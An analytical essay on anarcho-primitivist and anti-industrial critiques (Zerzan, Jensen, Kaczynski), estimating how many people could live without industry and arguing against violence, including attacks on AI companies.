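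None of these studies tested Bendell's recommendation to tell people that collapse is coming and then give them company and time to absorb it. He reports that his own students responded with creativity rather than apathy, but they were mature students who had chosen to study with him. Researchers could test the recommendation by randomly assigning volunteers to hear either that collapse is avoidable or that it is inevitable, giving half of each group regular meetings, and recording what everyone had done a year later.

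## The case for ending industrial civilization

Bendell expected industrial civilization to collapse and asked how to live through it, whereas abolitionists think it should end even if it could last. The most thorough of them are the anarcho-primitivists, who trace domination to agriculture or to civilization itself and want to undo both. Someone can think the end of industrial civilization would be desirable and still reject every plan to force it.

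An abolitionist can make a serious case without claiming that prehistoric life was idyllic. Mines, factories and industrial farms destroy other species' habitats, and wild mammals now make up only about 5 percent of the weight of all mammals, including people and livestock. Competition keeps governments and companies from restraining themselves for long. People lived without industry for some 300,000 years, so they can evidently live without it, while industry has produced nuclear weapons and may produce AI that nobody can control. If industrial civilization is going to fail anyway, it would be better for it to fail before it wipes out more species.

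Most of these claims are at least partly right. The case then depends on how many people could live without industry, and how well.

### Zerzan on symbols and farming

In *Future Primitive*, Zerzan asks why early humans made the same teardrop-shaped hand axe for about a million years. The archaeologists Thomas Wynn and John Gowlett argued that making one took planning and the ability to picture a shape in three dimensions, and Wynn thought it required the intelligence of a modern adult. Zerzan concludes that these people could have innovated but chose not to because they were content. In his view, they "evidently refused" the division of labour, farming and symbolic culture until very recently.

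John Zerzan uses "symbolic culture" to mean measured time, language, number and art. He thinks symbols distance people from their own experience and lead them to sort and control things. He guesses that work slowly became more specialized, which caused small rifts in the group, and that people developed ritual and art to cover up these rifts. In his account, shamans and other specialists then gained power over everyone else.

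In *Agriculture*, Zerzan argues that farming completed the process by turning land and animals into instruments of production. He calls stored grain the oldest form of capital, and says that social classes, forced labour, war and male violence against women followed. He rejects the theories that population growth, a changing climate or a lucky discovery led people to farm, and suspects that farming began in ritual, since people kept early sheep and goats for sacrifice. He concludes that liberation is impossible without ending agriculture.

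Zerzan is right that stored food makes it easier to rule people, because an official can tax a granary but not a berry patch. But rule based on stored food does not require farming. On the northwest coast of North America, people who lived on wild salmon and stored it for the winter had hereditary nobles and slaves.

Zerzan's claim about symbols is much weaker. People who went a million years without a new tool may not have thought of one. He also believed that art and ritual appeared suddenly, late in the Old Stone Age, but archaeologists have since found engraved pieces of ochre about 75,000 years old at Blombos Cave in South Africa, and beads that are older still. The most serious problem is that every foraging people anthropologists have met has language, music and ritual. Zerzan says these people are free, which they could not be if symbols brought domination. Fellow critics of civilization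 also had doubts, and Brubaker (1988) opened *Comments on John Zerzan's Critique of Agriculture* by asking whether farming was the ultimate source of alienation.

### Jensen's premises

Jensen, in *Endgame* (2006), lists twenty premises. Some are declarations, such as that the culture is insane and has an urge to destroy life. Five of them, slightly shortened, make up most of the argument:

1. Civilization can never be sustainable, least of all industrial civilization.
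2. Industrial civilization depends on widespread violence and would quickly collapse without it.
3. The needs of the natural world matter more than those of the economy.
4. This culture will never change voluntarily.
5. The longer people wait for the crash, the worse it will be for those who live through it and those who come after.

It follows that civilization should end soon. (The strategy of Deep Green Resistance, a group Jensen helped to start, is a further step.)

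Jensen supports the first premise by defining civilization as life in cities, which are too crowded to feed themselves and must bring in food and materials from elsewhere. He thinks this ruins the surrounding land, so cities need more land and take it by force. Many cities did take land by force, but the Nile flood renewed Egypt's fields every year, and those fields fed cities for about 5,000 years. The premise is more plausible for industry, because people can burn oil only once. It is less clear for metals, because people can recycle much of what they mine.

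The fourth premise is too absolute. Whalers had reduced the humpback population of the western South Atlantic to about 450, but it recovered to around 25,000 after governments restricted whaling. Jensen could fairly answer that whale oil had cheap substitutes by then and that saving one animal doesn't transform a culture. But he would then be claiming only that people give up destructive practices when they lose little by doing so. That claim is easier to defend, but it does not rule out change when people stand to lose less.

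The fifth premise is the reason for urgency. The United Nations expects world population to peak at a little over 10 billion in the 2080s and then fall, so a later crash would endanger more people up to the peak but fewer after it. More species would still disappear in the meantime, which gives people who prioritize wildlife a reason to hurry that people who mainly want to avoid human deaths don't have.

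### How many people could live without industry

Abolitionists disagree on what should replace industrial society. Hanson, in *Review of Endgame*, describes Jensen's position as largely anarcho-primitivist, while Penguin Random House, on its page for *Endgame* (2011), says the book leaves readers hoping for "a return to agrarian communal life". Zerzan wants no agriculture at all. Others would keep pre-industrial crafts such as smithing and milling. Kaczynski, for example, objected much less to tools that a village can make for itself than to technology that depends on large organizations.

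The number of survivors would vary enormously with how much technology people gave up. The mildest change, giving up only synthetic fertilizer, would leave enough food for about half of today's 8.3 billion people. People could stretch the food further by eating the grain they now give to animals. Half of the present grain harvest is about 1.5 billion tons, and 250 kilograms a year gives one person about 2,300 calories a day, so it could feed 6 billion if nobody wasted any. Both estimates assume that people would still have tractors, pumps and lorries.

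Without industry, farmers might harvest about a ton of grain per hectare, as many did before industrialization. The world's roughly 740 million hectares of grain fields would then yield 740 million tons. If farmers kept 15 percent for seed and fed 25 percent to oxen and horses, 444 million tons would remain, enough for 1.8 billion people. Other crops would add to the food supply, but poor transport would reduce how much reached people. Monbiot's limit of two billion therefore looks about right for a world that relied on preindustrial farming.

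Blacksmiths need mines and charcoal, and some people who want to abolish industrial civilization would give those up too. The Americas, with about a third of the world's ice-free land, had perhaps 60 million people in 1492, almost all without iron tools or ploughs. At the same density, the whole world would have about 180 million people.

Sahlins's *The Original Affluent Society* quotes an estimate of one person per 10 to 20 square miles for foraging nomads in South America. At that density, the world's 50 million square miles of ice-free land would support 2.5 to 5 million people. Rich coasts and rivers can support many more, but even ten times the higher figure is only 50 million.

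| Way of life | Rough number of people | Share of today's population | Generations to get there with one child per couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern farming without synthetic fertilizer | 4–6 billion | 48–72% | About 1 |
| Farming with pre-industrial crafts | About 2 billion | 24% | About 2 |
| Farming without iron or ploughs | About 180 million | 2% | 5–6 |
| Foraging | 2.5–50 million | 0.03–0.6% | 7–12 |

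In the last column, each generation is assumed to be half as large as the one before, although very few countries have birth rates that low. A world of farmers and blacksmiths could then come about within roughly a century without anyone dying early. Foraging would take between two and four centuries, and industry would have to keep running for most of that time to feed everyone else. Jensen's ninth premise, that some ways of reducing the population are less violent than others, is true. But the least violent way is slow, and the fifth step of the argument above is that there is no time. A world of foragers could come about soon only if more than 99 percent of people died.

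### How well foragers live

In the 1960s the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called hunter-gatherers the original affluent society, because they wanted little and could get it easily. His two main sources were a 1948 study in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, where people spent four or five hours a day getting and preparing food, and Richard Lee's four-week study of the Dobe !Kung in the Kalahari. Lee's figures came to about 15 hours a week for each adult, excluding cooking and toolmaking.

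Both studies were small. Sahlins himself had serious reservations about the Australian one, and Kaplan's *The Darker Side of the “Original Affluent Society”* (2000) explains how artificial it was. The researchers had persuaded nine adults from a mission station to live on wild food. The group had no children to feed, and on the fifth day several of the men set off to buy flour and rice. Lee later included housework and toolmaking, which raised the !Kung total to 44.5 hours a week for men and 40.1 for women.

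The anarchist Bob Black argues in *Primitive Affluence* that the fuller figures help Sahlins, and he has a point, because a wage worker's 40 hours leave out cooking, cleaning and shopping, which the comparison should also count. Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019), in *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, did this for eight small-scale societies, using 45,019 spot checks of what people were doing. Men who did no work for the market worked about 45 hours a week, and those who worked only for the market worked about 55 to 60. Women who did no market work worked about 53 hours, and the total hardly changed for women who did more of it. Only one of the eight peoples, the Efe of central Africa, lived mainly by foraging, and they worked the second least.

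Sahlins's argument is stronger when he compares foragers with farmers. *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time among Agta* (Dyble, Thorley and colleagues, 2019) compares ten camps of one people in the Philippines, which avoids many of the differences between cultures. In some camps all the work outside camp was foraging, while in others up to 80 percent was farming or other work. Across that range, the trend implies that the share of daylight hours that women spent at leisure fell by about 22 percentage points. Men's leisure showed no clear change. *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* reports that traditional farmers use more energy than foragers, who use about as much as Westerners. Early farmers probably worked harder than their foraging ancestors, which is a good argument against returning to village farming.

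Like the Amish, the Agta, who forage, benefit from neighbours who live differently. They trade about half of their meat and fish, mostly for rice, and get roughly two and a half to three and a half times as many calories in return. They could not do this in a world of foragers, because there would be no farmers to trade with.

Short hours also do not prove that people had enough to eat. Kaplan quotes the demographer Nancy Howell, who spent two years with the !Kung and found them very thin and often hungry at all times of the year. In 1974, high winds destroyed most of one area's mongongo nuts, a staple food, and people rested because there was nothing worth gathering. *!Kung nutritional status and the original "affluent society"*, a reanalysis of the 1960s data, describes their nutrition and health as precarious at best. Sahlins could answer that farmers and ranchers had already taken the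 good land, so earlier foragers probably ate better. That is reasonable, but that land is now under fields and cities, and the game would take a long time to come back.

Child mortality is the strongest evidence against going back. Volk and Atkinson (2013), in *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation*, collected figures from 20 hunter-gatherer and 43 historical populations. On average, about 27 percent of babies died before age one and 47 percent of children died before puberty, according to Quillette's *Burying a Child* (2018). Worldwide, about 4 percent now die before age 15. Farmers and townspeople before industry also had high rates, so the same objection applies to the milder kinds of abolition. A village that still knew about germs could save some children by boiling water and washing hands, but it would struggle to make vaccines and antibiotics.

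Hunter-gatherers who survived childhood often grew old. Gurven and Kaplan (2007), in *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers*, put the natural human life span at 68 to 78 years, and Spodek (2022), in *Dr. Michael Gurven, part 1*, quotes their figure of 72 for the most common age at which adult foragers die. This is compatible with the !Kung's life expectancy at birth of about 30. If 47 of every 100 people die at an average age of 3 and the other 53 at an average of 60, the overall average is 33. Do the Math's *Life Expectations* (2024), by a critic of modern society, uses these findings against the common belief that life without farming would be a virtual death sentence. The findings contradict that belief for adults who grew up foraging, but about half the children did not survive to adulthood.

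### Whether foragers were peaceful

Zerzan says that war and civilization are inseparable and that foragers did not fight over territory. Rates of violent death among foragers vary widely. Hawks, in *High adult mortality in some contemporary hunter-gatherers*, puts the yearly risk of death from homicide and war at 1 in 3,000 among the !Kung and 1 in 2,500 among the Hadza of Tanzania, but 1 in 200 among the Ache of Paraguay and 1 in 100 among the Hiwi of Venezuela before regular contact with outsiders. The !Kung rate is more than six times the present American homicide rate. At the Hiwi rate, a person would have a one in three chance of dying violently over 40 years.

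One explanation for the gap is that colonial governments in Africa had suppressed fighting before anthropologists arrived. Another, which favours the primitivists, is that settlers killed many of the Ache, so some of those deaths are evidence of harm by civilization rather than violence among foragers.

*Wildcat*, a defence of primitivism, replies that critics take their examples of violence from peoples who already farmed. This is true of some critics, but the Hiwi and Ache were foragers. So were the people buried at Jebel Sahaba in the Nile valley more than 13,000 years ago, before anyone there farmed. About two-thirds of the 61 skeletons have injuries, many of them from spears or arrows. Foragers could live fairly peacefully, but giving up agriculture would not ensure peace.

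### Objections from the left

The American anarchist Murray Bookchin attacked primitivism in *Social Anarchism or Lifestyle Anarchism* (1995). He thought it romanticized foragers and blamed machines for what capitalism did with them. Decades earlier he had argued that small, automated and ecologically sound machinery could free people from drudgery in self-governing towns. Lagarde (2022), in *What is to blame for our suffering*, sums up the dispute as a disagreement over whether technology or capitalism is to blame.

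Primitivists answer that Bookchin's machines need copper and steel, so somebody has to work in a mine, and that a mine poisons a river no matter who owns it. Soviet history supports them on pollution, since planners drained most of the Aral Sea to grow cotton under state ownership. Bookchin has the better argument about domination. Mining is unpleasant work, but law and politics determine whether miners are slaves, employees or partners.

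Disabled people and their allies raise the more urgent objection that an ideal of healthy people living without machines excludes people who depend on industrial technology. About nine million people have type 1 diabetes and would die without insulin, most of them within months. Others depend on dialysis, ventilators or powered wheelchairs.

Primitivists have three replies. First, Zerzan blames agriculture and civilization for cancer, heart disease and mental disorders, so he would expect fewer people to fall ill without them. He may be right about heart disease, but preventing an illness in future generations does nothing for someone who already has it. Second, early people looked after the disabled. A Neanderthal man from Shanidar Cave in Iraq lived for years with a withered arm and probably one blind eye, which he could hardly have done alone, but care cannot replace insulin. Third, an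 abolitionist could propose keeping the insulin factories open until the last present patient has died. That would protect those patients, but children born later would still develop diabetes and die of a disease that doctors once knew how to treat.

### Whether giving up progress would be a catastrophe

Many researchers who study existential risk would call the end of industrial civilization a catastrophe even if it caused no early deaths and a few million foragers then lived contentedly for a very long time. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's first definition of such a risk, which covers anything that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His later list of existential risks includes both extinction and permanent stagnation, in which people survive but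 never develop the most advanced technology possible. The reasoning is that advanced technology could allow vastly more people to live, for much longer and in better conditions, and that the absence of those lives would be a loss even if nobody alive regretted it.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticized this definition in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that it depends on what they called a techno-utopian approach, which assumes that humanity should aim for the most advanced technology and the greatest total value possible. Most people have never agreed to that aim, and someone content with a small, lasting society would not see falling short of it as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which future is best. They also pointed out that pursuing advanced technology creates much of the danger.

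Cremer and Kemp are right that "potential" is not a neutral word. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes a later version of the definition, which refers to the potential for "desirable future development". Zerzan could accept that wording and say that farming destroyed this potential 10,000 years ago. Under this definition, the foraging life he favors counts as an existential catastrophe only if we also assume that desirable development requires advanced technology.

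Defenders of Bostrom's view can argue, without appealing to utopia, that some natural threats can be met only with advanced technology. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbital period by about half an hour. A large asteroid will eventually head for Earth, and a society of foragers would have no way to deflect it.

How much this matters depends on the time scale. The philosopher Toby Ord's educated guess is that the risk of existential catastrophe from all natural causes is about 1 in 10,000 per century, and that the total risk for the coming century is 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human aims. If the total stayed at 1 in 6 every century, an industrial civilization would have a 16 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years, while foragers facing only natural risks would have a 99.9 percent chance. If industrial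 civilization survived this century and then reduced all risks to almost nothing, its chance would stay at about 83 percent. The foragers' chance would take roughly 180,000 years to fall that low. The asteroid argument therefore works only for someone who considers time spans this long and trusts people to make their technology safe.

People who returned to foraging would also have to remain foragers. Dyble and colleagues note that people in several parts of the world independently began farming from about 12,500 years ago, and that farming had become the main way of life by 5,000 years ago. Zerzan himself writes that foragers suffered near-total genocide as farming spread. A foraging world would have no government to forbid farming, and a group that took it up could soon feed more people than its neighbours.

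## How the critique becomes an argument for violence

Very few critics of industrial civilization have attacked anyone. To get from the critique to a bomb, someone has to accept five premises:

1. Nobody can reform the technological system piece by piece.
2. The system will not stop by itself before it does irreparable harm.
3. Letting it continue would be worse than making it collapse.
4. Violence can end it, or at least slow it down.
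5. Killing people is permissible for that purpose.

Kaczynski also thought the system would eventually destroy itself. The phrase about irreparable harm matters because there would be no need to attack a system that was going to collapse soon and harmlessly.

The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. Someone who thinks each premise is 80 percent likely to be true, independently of the others, should think there is only about a 33 percent chance that all five are true.

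In *Stop the Machines*, Lubrano (2025) uses "anti-technology extremism" for a current of thought whose followers have given up on reform and want to destroy modern technology by force. He finds it among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-fascists and eco-extremists, who see themselves as nature's avengers. The table compares some of these people with milder critics. It also includes Deep Green Resistance and Andreas Malm, a Swedish human ecologist who defends the sabotage of fossil-fuel equipment.

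| | Reform fails | It will not stop in time | Collapse is better | Violence works | Killing is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul | Yes | Probably | Never argued it | No | No |
| Mumford | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Kingsnorth and Hine | Yes | Yes | Partly | Do not propose it | No |
| Malm | No | Yes | No | Yes, against fossil fuels | No |
| Deep Green Resistance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepts deaths from collapse |
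| Kaczynski | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eco-extremists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but revenge matters more | Yes |

Kingsnorth wanted people to live through a crash, not cause one. The anarchists Lubrano describes mostly attack buildings and equipment and tend to avoid killing, while eco-extremists favour indiscriminate violence. Eco-extremists do not expect to win or to build a better society, so evidence that attacks fail would probably not change their minds.

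### Ellul and Mumford on violence

Ellul thought violence was a normal part of every society, and he rejected it for that very reason. In *Violence* (1969), he argued that Christians are free only if they can refuse to do what circumstances seem to require. In its chapter "The Fight of Faith", he called it a great mistake to think that whatever is necessary is legitimate. Much later he described himself as an anarchist but wrote that he was against violence "no matter what the motivation", according to Libertarian Christian Institute's *Anarchy and Christianity* (2010). A bomber who chooses a method purely for its effectiveness is also using technique, by Ellul's definition.

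Readers who do not share his faith can still consider his claim that violence has no limits. In a passage reproduced in Patheos' *Quote of the Week*, he reasons that a torturer who fails to get important information will go on to worse torture. The history of the Luddites partly supports him. The Yorkshire croppers went from breaking machines to murder, but the Nottinghamshire knitters seldom harmed anyone, so violence can escalate but does not always do so.

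Ellul's idea of violence is too broad, like his idea of technique. *Ellul on Biblical Violence* (Bassac, 2023) explains that Ellul recognized no subtypes of violence. Without them, it is hard to say why shooting a driver is so much worse than smashing the car.

Mumford thought that the megamachine produced both obedient employees and destructive, even murderous, rebels. *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society* (1996), an essay in *Fifth Estate*, an American anarchist paper that opposed industrial technology, applies his description of the rebel to Kaczynski. Mumford was not a pacifist, and had urged Americans to fight Hitler, but he hoped change would come from people who withdrew from the system and refused to conform, with Thoreau as his model.

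The essay is sympathetic to Kaczynski and calls for his pardon, but it rejects his methods. It also reports that Zerzan praised Kaczynski's critique "in acts as well as words" while objecting that mail bombs were too random and the harm to bystanders unjustifiable. Praise for the acts is hard to reconcile with those objections.

### Moen's reply to Kaczynski

The Norwegian philosopher Ole Martin Moen gives a careful reply to Kaczynski in *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019). He grants that technology is developing quickly, that nobody can predict its effects, and that competition makes it hard to control. He mainly objects that Kaczynski judges technology by moral standards under which it is bound to compare badly.

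Kaczynski admitted, for example, that people without industry are powerless against disease, but said that they can accept it stoically. He did not grant that an office worker could accept bureaucracy in the same way, because disease is nobody's fault, whereas industrial society imposes its harms. He also acknowledged that people are legally free to live in the wild, as he did, but thought this freedom worthless because society had given it to them. By these standards, vaccines and sewers hardly count as benefits.

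Kaczynski has a partial defence, since many people would rather fall ill than go to prison, even if prison were more comfortable, because they resent being under someone else's power. But this shows only that domination is an extra harm, not that a child's death from measles is a minor one.

Kaczynski also assumed that industrial society could end only in human extinction or in a comfortable captivity like that of *Brave New World*. Moen points out that Kaczynski gave no argument for this, although he insisted elsewhere that no society can predict its own development for long. Kaczynski thought death preferable to a long but empty life and wanted to make that choice for everyone, although people are entitled to make it for themselves.

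Kaczynski wanted a small, dedicated movement to wait for a crisis and then bring down the system in the United States. He expected the shock to the world economy to give revolutionaries in other countries their chance. Moen replies that the shutdown would have to be worldwide and well coordinated, because any country that kept its technology would gain an advantage over the rest, as Kaczynski's own argument about competition implies. To prevent a recovery, the revolutionaries would also have to destroy the world's technical libraries and imprison or kill most people with a scientific education. After using advanced technology to win, they would all have to give it up.

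Moen suspects that Kaczynski did not need to believe the plan would work. If nothing in industrial society is worth keeping, even a hopeless revolution sacrifices nothing of value. That explains much about Kaczynski, but Moen's reply is less effective against Jensen, who cares most about other species and could accept everything Moen says about sewers and vaccines. Jensen would still need to show that attacks could bring the system down.

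### Whether attacks work

The best evidence that violence can work is that the early machine-breakers delayed the adoption of machinery in some districts. But they had thousands of supporters, their employers lived nearby, and the machines were small and scattered. They also wanted something that an employer could grant.

Kaczynski had none of these advantages, and the computer industry grew enormously during his bombing campaign. The violence did bring him readers. He wrote that "we've had to kill people" to make a lasting impression on the public, and two newspapers printed his essay because he threatened to kill more. Joy later took a passage of his seriously, and Lubrano finds his influence in all three extremist currents. But neither the bombings nor this attention slowed the technologies he opposed.

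Fifth Estate argues that his campaign gave the police a pretext to harass activists, and that an attempt to destabilize society would probably drive frightened people closer to the state. This seems likely, because someone who loses electricity in an attack will usually want power stations to be better guarded rather than closed.

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns by political movements between 1900 and 2006 and found that about half of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against about a quarter of the violent ones. *You can't trust violence*, an essay by a campaigner against AI risk, cites their work but notes that those movements sought independence or a change of regime, not a narrower policy. Movements may also turn to violence because their situation is hopeless, which would make violence look less effective than it is.

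One commenter on Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), an essay against attacks on AI companies, further objected that successful groups tend to hide or excuse their past violence, so the statistics miss it. Another, who had reviewed studies of protest, was 80 percent confident that violent protest does not work but only 40 percent confident that it backfires. The evidence supports about that much confidence, and none of it suggests that a small group could bring down a worldwide economy.

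### Damaging property

In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), Malm argues that climate protesters have been too peaceful. Fossil fuels already kill people, he says, and decades of petitions and marches have not stopped companies from investing in them. He points out that movements now famous for their moderation, such as the women's suffrage campaign, had militant wings that pressured governments. He wants activists to sabotage equipment that burns or carries fossil fuels, beginning with the luxuries of the rich, until investors lose confidence and governments close the industry down. He calls this violence but insists that activists must not hurt people.

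Malm is a Marxist, not an anti-industrial critic. He wants governments to replace fossil fuels with other energy, so he thinks they can partly reform the system. He also concedes that American radical environmentalists achieved little despite sabotaging many targets for years. He blames this on their isolation from any mass movement.

His idea that militants help moderates has some experimental support. In two online experiments with 2,772 people, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used tactics such as property destruction. But the descriptions participants read clearly separated the two groups. In practice, opponents will try to blame the moderates for what the militants do.

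The historical evidence is also less clear than Malm suggests. The British suffragettes ended their campaign of arson and window-breaking in 1914, and Parliament gave some women the vote in 1918. Historians still disagree about whether the militants helped. The Canadian writer James Wilt complained that Malm says too little about the prison sentences activists would face.

The distinction between people and property is important but hard to maintain in practice. *You can't trust violence* accepts the distinction and still counts attacks on property as violence. Owners may use force to defend what they own, and anyone who sets fire to a building risks hurting someone inside. Most of the public will also call such attacks violence, whatever definition the activists prefer.

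Deep Green Resistance shows a deeper problem with the distinction between attacking property and attacking people. In the 2011 book of the same name, Aric McBay, Lierre Keith and Jensen propose two movements, one that would campaign openly and legally and another that would secretly sabotage infrastructure until the industrial economy could not recover. The organization says its own members do only the legal part. The sabotage would not target people directly, but people depend on the infrastructure for food, water and medicine. Successful sabotage would therefore kill billions, whereas the sabotage Malm advocates would kill people only if something went wrong.

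Jensen answers that a later crash would kill even more people. Suppose that a world without industry could feed two billion people. A collapse now would then kill about 6.3 billion, and one at the expected population peak in the 2080s about 8.3 billion. Forcing a collapse now would reduce the expected number of deaths only if the later one were more than 76 percent likely. Even then, most people alive today would otherwise die of other causes before the 2080s, so an early collapse would take decades of life from many of those it killed.

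Kaczynski warned that turning the machines off would one day amount to suicide. Fifth Estate remarks that people already depend on them, so he was recommending the suicide he had warned about.

### If the danger is AI

A newer version of the argument replaces the claim that collapse would be better with the claim that advanced AI will kill everyone, so it does not require anyone to dislike industry. Some people conclude that anyone who sincerely believes this should attack AI companies. *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many examples of this reasoning, mostly from people who do not believe the claim about AI and want to show that those who do are cowards or liars.

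Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about AI for more than two decades and thinks that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, but he rejects the inference that this justifies violence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that a ban has to work everywhere, because an AI built in one country could kill people in all the others. If an executive disappeared, the company would appoint another. If a company closed, its researchers would move to competitors, and other customers would buy its chips. Stopping 5 percent of AI research would therefore only delay the outcome slightly rather than save 5 percent of humanity.

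He compares the attacker to a parent who kills puppies to cure a child's cancer. Killing them does not work, however sick the child is. One reader objected that the comparison is unfair because Sam Altman has some influence over AI, while puppies have no effect on cancer. Another suggested that an attacker might hope to frighten others away from the industry.

These better versions of the case for attacks still fail. Companies can pay for bodyguards. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that threats may then shift to local officials, who have no such protection. Those officials are among the few people who can legally refuse a data centre. *You can't trust violence* adds that attacks would help governments justify crackdowns and treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international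 agreements harder.

A higher estimate of the danger also gives people more reason to avoid an attack that might backfire. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Suppose that AI has a 50 percent chance of killing all 8.3 billion people, and that a treaty would halve the risk. If an attack made the treaty one percentage point less likely, expected deaths would rise by about 21 million. If the original risk were 10 percent, the same setback would raise them by about 4 million.

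Critics accuse Yudkowsky of inconsistency because he wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He answers that he was describing how states might enforce a treaty. People can learn what a law forbids and avoid punishment by obeying it, but nobody can predict what a lone attacker will do. One of his readers objected that states can be unpredictable too, and are sometimes the worst offenders. This is true, and an airstrike on a nuclear-armed country could go terribly wrong. But a government can negotiate a treaty, publish it and give warnings before acting, and voters can replace the government.

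Garry's List, a hostile commentary, complains that Yudkowsky's restraint is strategic rather than moral, because he says only that attacks would not work. It is fair to want a moral objection too, and Mowshowitz makes one, writing that such violence would be immoral even if it worked. He adds that people focus on effectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees about the morality.

Another argument against violence does not depend on who is right about AI. Mowshowitz reports threats against critics of AI from people who think it will cure diseases and that anyone who delays it is therefore a murderer. If a sincere belief that millions of lives are at stake were enough to justify an attack, it would justify attacks by both sides.

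After someone attacked Altman's home in April 2026, the campaign groups PauseAI and StopAI both condemned the violence and said the suspect had never been a member (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he had no role in the organization but had posted 34 messages on its public chat server, and moderators had warned him about one of them. The head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called the attack "utterly indefensible" (*FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home*, 2026).

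StopAI's nonviolence policy covers property as well as people, and PauseAI rejects all illegal activity, but these policies cannot guarantee how everyone will behave. *You can't trust violence* was written by someone who had telephoned AI companies the previous year to warn them about a former StopAI leader who had disappeared after hinting at violence.

### Whether apocalyptic language contributes

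A group can condemn violence and still use language that encourages it. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* says that dangerous rhetoric about AI has been out of control for years. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026), who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues more carefully that people who expect the end of the world will take greater risks to prevent it, and that the Islamic State used such expectations to justify its brutality.

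She directs much of her criticism at the industry. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* cited that statement when Altman asked everyone to tone down their rhetoric after the attack. It would be odd to blame campaigners for repeating what the people building AI have said themselves.

Apocalyptic belief is a very poor predictor of violence. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans, or about 100 million adults, said they were living in the end times. Almost none of them have attacked anyone. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence by mid-April. Frightening language could still push a few unstable people towards violence, but there are too few cases to measure the effect. One speaker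 quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) sensibly argues that it is wrong to blame the AI safety community, but that the community should keep working to prevent radicalization.

Staying silent about the danger of AI would be a bad way to prevent violence, because if the danger is real, people need to hear about it in order to vote on it. Mowshowitz thinks campaigners should say plainly how likely they think extinction is, but should stop calling AI developers murderers or saying that the companies brought violence on themselves. The distinction is useful because calling someone a murderer suggests that they deserve to be hurt, while estimating the risk of extinction does not.

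AI optimists can also contribute to this shift. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. An executive who says that nobody can stop AI implies to frightened listeners that petitions and elections are useless. PauseAI argues that organized, peaceful campaigns give such people something better to do than act alone. This is untested but plausible, especially when the campaigns sometimes win, as opponents of new data centres did in St. Charles.

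## The record of anti-technology violence

Very few people have acted on the argument for violence. The best known is Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. The dead were the owner of a computer shop, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist who opened a parcel addressed to his predecessor. Kaczynski pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023.

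### Where Kaczynski got his ideas

Both sides in the court case had reasons to play down Kaczynski's ideas. His lawyers blamed the bombings on mental illness, while the prosecutors called him a sadistic killer who used ideology as a cover. The prosecutors quoted a 1971 journal entry in which he gave his motive as "simply personal revenge". Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, points out that Kaczynski went on in the same entry to wish for revenge on "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment" for what it was doing to freedom. Fleming concludes that the revenge was both personal and political. Kaczynski's psychology may explain why he became violent, but it cannot explain why he attacked scientists and executives rather than people he had quarrelled with.

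Journalists and politicians have often called Kaczynski an ecoterrorist. Fleming tested this label against Kaczynski's journals, drafts and letters now held in two university archives. The FBI had seized many of these papers from his cabin. They show that he took his criticism of technology mainly from Ellul. He took his theory of human needs from the zoologist Desmond Morris, who compared city dwellers to animals in a zoo, and the psychologist Martin Seligman, who studied helplessness.

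Kaczynski argued that people need goals that take real effort, and need to reach a fair number of them. He called this the "power process". In his account, foragers went through it whenever they looked for food. People in industrial societies hardly have to struggle to survive, so they take up "surrogate activities" such as sport, research or political campaigning, which he thought could not fully satisfy them.

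Only one of Kaczynski's main concepts, "wild nature", came from an environmental writer, the historian Roderick Nash. He did not hear of the radical environmental group Earth First! until about 1987, nearly a decade after he began sending bombs. He admitted that a rational plan might one day solve the world's environmental problems. Clean technology could satisfy many environmentalists, but Kaczynski would still have wanted to destroy industrial society, because nature under careful management would no longer be wild.

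Fleming makes a strong case, but environmentalism still had some influence on Kaczynski's bombings. He read radical environmental papers and apparently used one to choose some of his targets.

### How rarely environmentalists kill

Whether Kaczynski is labeled an environmentalist matters because his attacks make up most of the evidence that environmentalists kill people. Michael Loadenthal studied 11,562 illegal incidents connected with the environmental and animal rights movements from 1973 to 2010. As Fleming reports, only four, or about one in 2,900, were fatal attacks, and Kaczynski carried out three of them. The fourth was the 2002 murder of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. His killer was an animal rights activist but said he had acted to protect Muslims. If Fleming is right about Kaczynski, environmentalists may not have committed any of the four.

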